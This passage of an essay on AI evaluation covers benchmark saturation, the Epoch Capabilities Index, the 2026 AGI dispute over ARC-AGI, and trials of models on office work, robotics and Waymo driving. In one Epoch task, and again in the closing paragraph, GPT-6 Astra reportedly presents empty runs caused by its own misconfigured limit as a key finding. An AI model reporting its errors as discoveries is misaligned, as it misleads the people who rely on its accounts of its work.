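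Larger tests had lower values, though the formula partly guarantees this, because more questions mean a smaller $SE$. Of the tests less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Private tests did no better than public ones, but only four tests were private. Secrecy may well make little difference, since it prevents leaks but doesn't stop models from getting better.

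### Five tests and how long they lasted

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The table compares five benchmarks whose designers presented them as hard for AI. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic subjects.

| Test | Published | Best score at first | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 90.5% by early 2026 | about 6 years |
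| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 96.0% in September 2026 (Diamond) | under 3 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | 65.0% with tools in September 2026 | 20 months, not yet near the maximum |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 10% | over 90% in July 2026 | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | 99.9% in September 2026, with the developer's memory features | 5 months |

The table reflects the speed of recent progress more than the quality of the tests. The three ARC tests lasted six years, sixteen months and five months, but models reached these scores on all three within a single year. Most of ARC-AGI-1's six years came before 2024, and in that time the best score rose only from about 20% to 34%. A test released just before a period of fast progress will have a short life however good it is.

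In a February 2026 paper, Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as an expert-made test that was still unsaturated despite long exposure. By July, leading models were scoring 97.5% on the first version of the test.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are further from full marks, but the models also rank differently on it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and the older Fable 5 scored 63.8%, both ahead of Astra's 57.2%, although Astra beat them on GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2.

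### Joining many tests on one scale

When a test saturates, researchers lose the means to compare new models with old ones, because the old ones scored close to zero on the harder test that replaces it. The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve this by putting models and tests on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

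$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

This invented example has three models and two tests. Both tests have $\alpha_b = 1$, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
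|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 4 |

Model B's 88% on the easy test puts it at 2. B scored 12% on the hard test, so that test is 2 units above B, at 4. Model C scored 50% on the hard test, which puts C at 4 as well. Models A and C have never taken the same test, but we can compare them through B. The formula predicts that C would get 98% on the easy test and A would get 2% on the hard one.

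Ho and colleagues looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 real scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The fit put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale and calculates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on it since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6, but their 90% uncertainty ranges overlap.

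The method is weakest for the newest tests. Few models have done well on them, so there is little data on where their curves rise, and Ho and colleagues thought the difficulty estimates for these tests were probably too high. In December 2025, one of the hardest tests on their scale was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Nine months later, Astra scored 97.6% on the test's second version. Some of that gain was real progress, so the score doesn't show how far off the estimate was.

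A single number also can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on programming and worse on a test with images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. A model's place on the scale doesn't show whether it can do a particular task, such as counting mugs. The scale includes no people, so it doesn't show whether models learn as people do.

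The index also cannot correct errors in the scores it combines. Leaked questions, practice on similar questions and wrong answer keys all affect those scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks whose results a program can mark. Most of the 38 tests in the index share this bias, so combining them does not remove it.

A combined score can hide a large change on a single test. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a composite, Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. On ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

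### The AGI dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge. The company's launch materials made no such claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Hindustan Times notes that days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

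ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize and OpenAI also define AGI differently. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's Charter reserves the term for systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work, whereas ARC Prize asks whether a system can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. ARC-AGI-3 has little bearing on OpenAI's definition. AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step office work, is more relevant, and Astra scored 41.4% on it.

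Critics accuse AI sceptics of moving the goalposts by treating a test as decisive while machines fail it and as inadequate once a machine passes. The blogger Alberto offers a mild example. In July he wrote that there would be no AGI until models had saturated every version of ARC-AGI, "and even then, we may have to wait". In September, with the third version saturated, he wrote that "the only benchmark left is reality" and asked whether Astra would raise world GDP by 5% or 10%. He had allowed for this in July, and the fourth version was still to come, but the new standard is much harder to meet.

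The usual reply is that nobody ever said passing would be enough. This is more accurate for the later ARC tests than for the first. When its competition began in 2024, ARC Prize described ARC-AGI as "the only AI eval which measures general intelligence". Readers could reasonably infer that a system with full marks would be an AGI, although the description does not strictly say so. The position was clearer by 2025, when *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a forum post introducing one of his talks, said that high scores measure progress towards AGI but do not show that a system has reached it. ARC Prize says it gave the same warning when it launched ARC-AGI-3.

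The rules of ARC-AGI-3 changed in the models' favour after its launch. The human baseline became easier in April, and general memory features were accepted in July.

ARC Prize was wrong, however, to predict that models would need more actions than people even in games they could finish. It expected this difference to last, but the difference disappeared within six months, with Astra. The mistake should lower confidence in ARC Prize's predictions about the next such difference, but it doesn't contradict the warning that full marks would not prove AGI.

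A reader's comment on Alberto's July post says that ARC-AGI can refute a claim of human-level intelligence but never prove one, so that even a score of 100% would be irrelevant. The first part is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. Suppose that someone gives a 20% probability that a system is an AGI by some agreed definition, and thinks that an AGI would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a lesser system 30% of the time. A failure should lower the probability to about 2%, and a pass should raise it to

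$$\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.3}\approx44\%.$$

If failing a test counts against a system, passing must count in its favour. How much it counts depends on how easily a lesser system could pass. If practice on similar games would let a lesser system pass 70% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 25%. The commenter's real complaint is about such practice, which is a good reason to give a pass less weight but not to ignore it.

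### ARC-AGI-4 and what to settle beforehand

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

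Invention is harder to mark than a grid puzzle because an answer key can't contain a new idea. One solution would be to score the result instead, for instance by asking for a method faster than any known and timing it. Setting a human baseline is also difficult. Members of the public could solve the tasks in earlier ARC tests in a 90-minute session, but few people invent anything in that time.

People will also disagree about what counts as invention. ARC Prize writes on its website that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. Yet Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, after mathematicians had failed for more than 160 years. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks the system did this by searching exhaustively once someone had stated the problem formally, using the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. A mathematician might reply that such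 a proof needs new ideas, wherever the problem came from. Unless ARC Prize says in advance which results would count as invention, both sides could claim that ARC-AGI-4 supports them.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, argues that testers should state their assumptions about capability explicitly. Akhtar and colleagues add that designers should decide at the start when to revise or retire a test. Rules set in advance can prevent disputes over results, as in the ARC-AGI-2 competition. The organisers fixed the 85% target, the hardware and the ban on internet access, so it was clear whether the four winning teams had passed. But the rules settled only who won the prize, because no claim about general intelligence depended on the result.

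To settle more than that, a test would need to come with a prediction about performance on another task. For example, its designers might predict that any system scoring 90%, with its usual memory features and a stated budget, will also learn an unfamiliar accounting program from the manual in no more attempts than a new employee needs. They would also have to say how much practice on similar tasks they allow, and developers would have to disclose how much their systems had. If a system passed the test but failed with the accounting program, the test would have measured something narrower than its designers thought. If it succeeded at both, anyone who had agreed beforehand that the prediction was fair would find the result hard to dismiss.

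## How AI systems do in work outside benchmarks

A benchmark score is useful to an employer only if it predicts how well a system will do the employer's work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on real tasks from its office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

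### Eleven tasks at a research organisation

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of such a trial, which gave earlier models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

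In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch marked AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for changes. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean that they could do two thirds of the job.

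In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A person could also easily set the limit too low, but so many empty answers should lead them to check the limit.

In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and had to design a graphic. It crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple chart. Leading models are good at inferring the rules of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles from examples, but they can check those rules exactly, which they can't do with a house style. In general, the leading models did best on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worst on work that needed judgement.

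This is a small trial, and a single organisation chose the tasks, set the standard and judged the results. Another office might accept a crowded chart. The employee standard describes work that Epoch would accept. Many new employees would not meet it at the first attempt without asking questions, so it is not a human baseline.

Epoch also dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps attention on what models can't yet do, but it lowers the average. If the chart had counted as a twelfth task with full marks, and all tasks had equal weight, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%.

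The ranking of models at work doesn't conflict much with their ranking on benchmarks. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, and they roughly tied at work. At the recent pace of progress on the index, a three-point gain takes less than three months. But no score on the index marks a model as good enough to employ, so even first place doesn't show that a model can be left to do a job.

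Reports from other workplaces are similar but less systematic. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes Every, a company with a team of 30 that tries new models on its own programming, writing and design. Nobody there who tried GPT-6.2 Astra switched back to it. The team found its writing worse than before and said it stopped too soon on long programming jobs. Yet the model had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and other users quoted in the newsletter praised it for hard mathematics. All of these users knew which model they were using, so their expectations may have influenced their opinions.

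A much broader test, the Remote Labor Index, uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but newer models may still fail for the same reasons. In 45.6% of the failures the work was below a professional standard, and in 35.7% the files were incomplete or malformed.

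### A simulated robot with laundry to load

Physical work also requires moving objects. On 25 November, the testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Although this is a benchmark rather than a record of real work, its ten tasks are ordinary household and industrial jobs.

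The model receives images from a camera on the robot's head and writes code to direct the robot, while separate software keeps the robot balanced. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model gets five practice runs per task, during which it can save instructions for itself. The scored attempts then use scenes with a different layout, different lighting and other changes, so a model that had saved only the number of steps to take before turning would fail.

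The table shows the scores alongside the October figures for the capabilities index, where Mantell and Stewart give them. The scores include credit for partly finished tasks.

| Model | Robot test, out of 100 | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 | 169 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | 169 |
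| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | 166 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 tie on the index but are 16 points apart here, so the index is at best a rough guide to this kind of work. Scores are also rising fast. Fable 5.2 scored almost double what Fable 5.1 did.

All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. It completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall, so if full marks mean ten successes out of ten, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

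None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven models broke it at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

The changed scenes may have had little to do with these failures, because the main difficulty was gripping things. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. A model that can't pick up a shirt during practice runs won't do so in a new room either. Measuring generalisation would require comparing each model's last practice runs with its scored attempts.

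### What the controls contribute

Like the babies who drop their toys, a language model may fail at a physical task because of poor motor control. The company Robocurve tested this with robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It changed the control software but kept the same model, OpenAI's Astra, and the same limit on calls to it. The new software let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in a single response.

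| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of AI processing per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but if the controls had made no difference, chance would have split the 15 successes this unevenly only about 3% of the time. At least half of the original failures on this task therefore seem to have been due to the controls, though this is a single, fairly simple task.

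Performance also depends on the model. Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with other leading models in the same harness on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, GPT-6 Astra 29.8% and Fable 5.1 27.6%, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The models shared the same controls, so the controls can't explain the 35-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 improved on robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on.

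Neither experiment explains why the laundry stayed on the floor. A good test would be to let people operate the simulated robot through the same commands and camera. If they couldn't load the machine either, the fault would lie in the robot's hands or the controls. Other robots can handle cloth. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson believed home robots were 15 years away when he set a series of challenges for humanoid robots, but robots were folding laundry within months.

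### Waymo's cars and the closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis provide evidence from long use on public roads. The company began freeway rides in California in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway service, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles, updated their software and resumed the service in July.

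On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. The company says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

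In its recall filing, Waymo gave two possible reasons for the earlier incidents. The cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or they might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Either problem leads to the same result, as with the upside-down robot in the visual tests.

By November, Waymo's developers had already tried to fix the problem with construction zones. KataGo also lost to new versions of a trap after training against old ones. But the comparison is limited, because nobody was searching for closures that would defeat Waymo's cars, and it isn't clear how the November closure differed from those in May. The update may have worked only on closures like the earlier ones, or it may never have worked reliably.

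### A better average with rare failures

Waymo's cars nevertheless seem to be much safer than human drivers on average. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November.

Both findings can be true, as a hypothetical crash rate shows. Suppose human drivers would have had one injury crash per million miles, or 270 over the same 270 million miles. With 82% fewer, Waymo would have had about 49. If the ten cars that drove into closed lanes in May and November had each caused another injury crash, the total would have been 59, still 78% fewer than for human drivers.

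Rare situations come up often in a large service. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so something that happens once in 100,000 trips happens about five times a week. Its cars also share software, so a weakness in it can affect every car that reaches the same road closure. The average risk to passengers may be low while the road crew at the closure faces a much higher one. A count of crashes doesn't show who bears the risk or how badly people could be hurt.

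The average also covers some roads and conditions more than others. Waymo's public freeway service had run for only about six months before the May pause, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. The 82% is therefore weaker evidence about freeways, where the ban applies.

### What observed work can and cannot show

In everyday use, AI systems meet cases that nobody selected because people find them easy or because a model has failed them. Waymo's cars passed school buses with their stop signs out and drove into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A tester might not have thought to include either situation. Failures in everyday use also have real consequences, so companies and regulators have a reason to investigate ones that would lower a benchmark score by only a point or two.

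Evidence from real work mainly lacks control over what is new to the system. Epoch partly addressed this by testing models on Slay the Spire, a video game from nearly a decade ago that the models knew a lot about, and on its sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but Astra's success evidently did not depend only on old guides to the first game. Researchers have no comparable new version of a job at Epoch or a drive through San Francisco to test systems on.

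A matched group of people is also hard to find. Waymo decides where and when its cars operate, and it paused service in Georgia and Texas because of flooded streets, whereas human drivers may have to go to work in the rain. A fair comparison has to allow for this difference. Waymo has the best data, but it also has an interest in the result. For office work, an employer could randomly assign tasks from the same pool to models and new employees, then have people mark the work without knowing whether a model or a person did it.

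Both observed work and benchmarks show that AI systems improve quickly and do best when a task has a clear goal and a way to check progress. The two differ most on how close the systems come to human performance. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but it missed about a third of the requirements for work at Epoch. In the games, the screen changed after every move, and a wrong theory soon led to an unexpected result. In the pilot experiment, the unexpected result was the empty answers, which Astra wrote up as a discovery.
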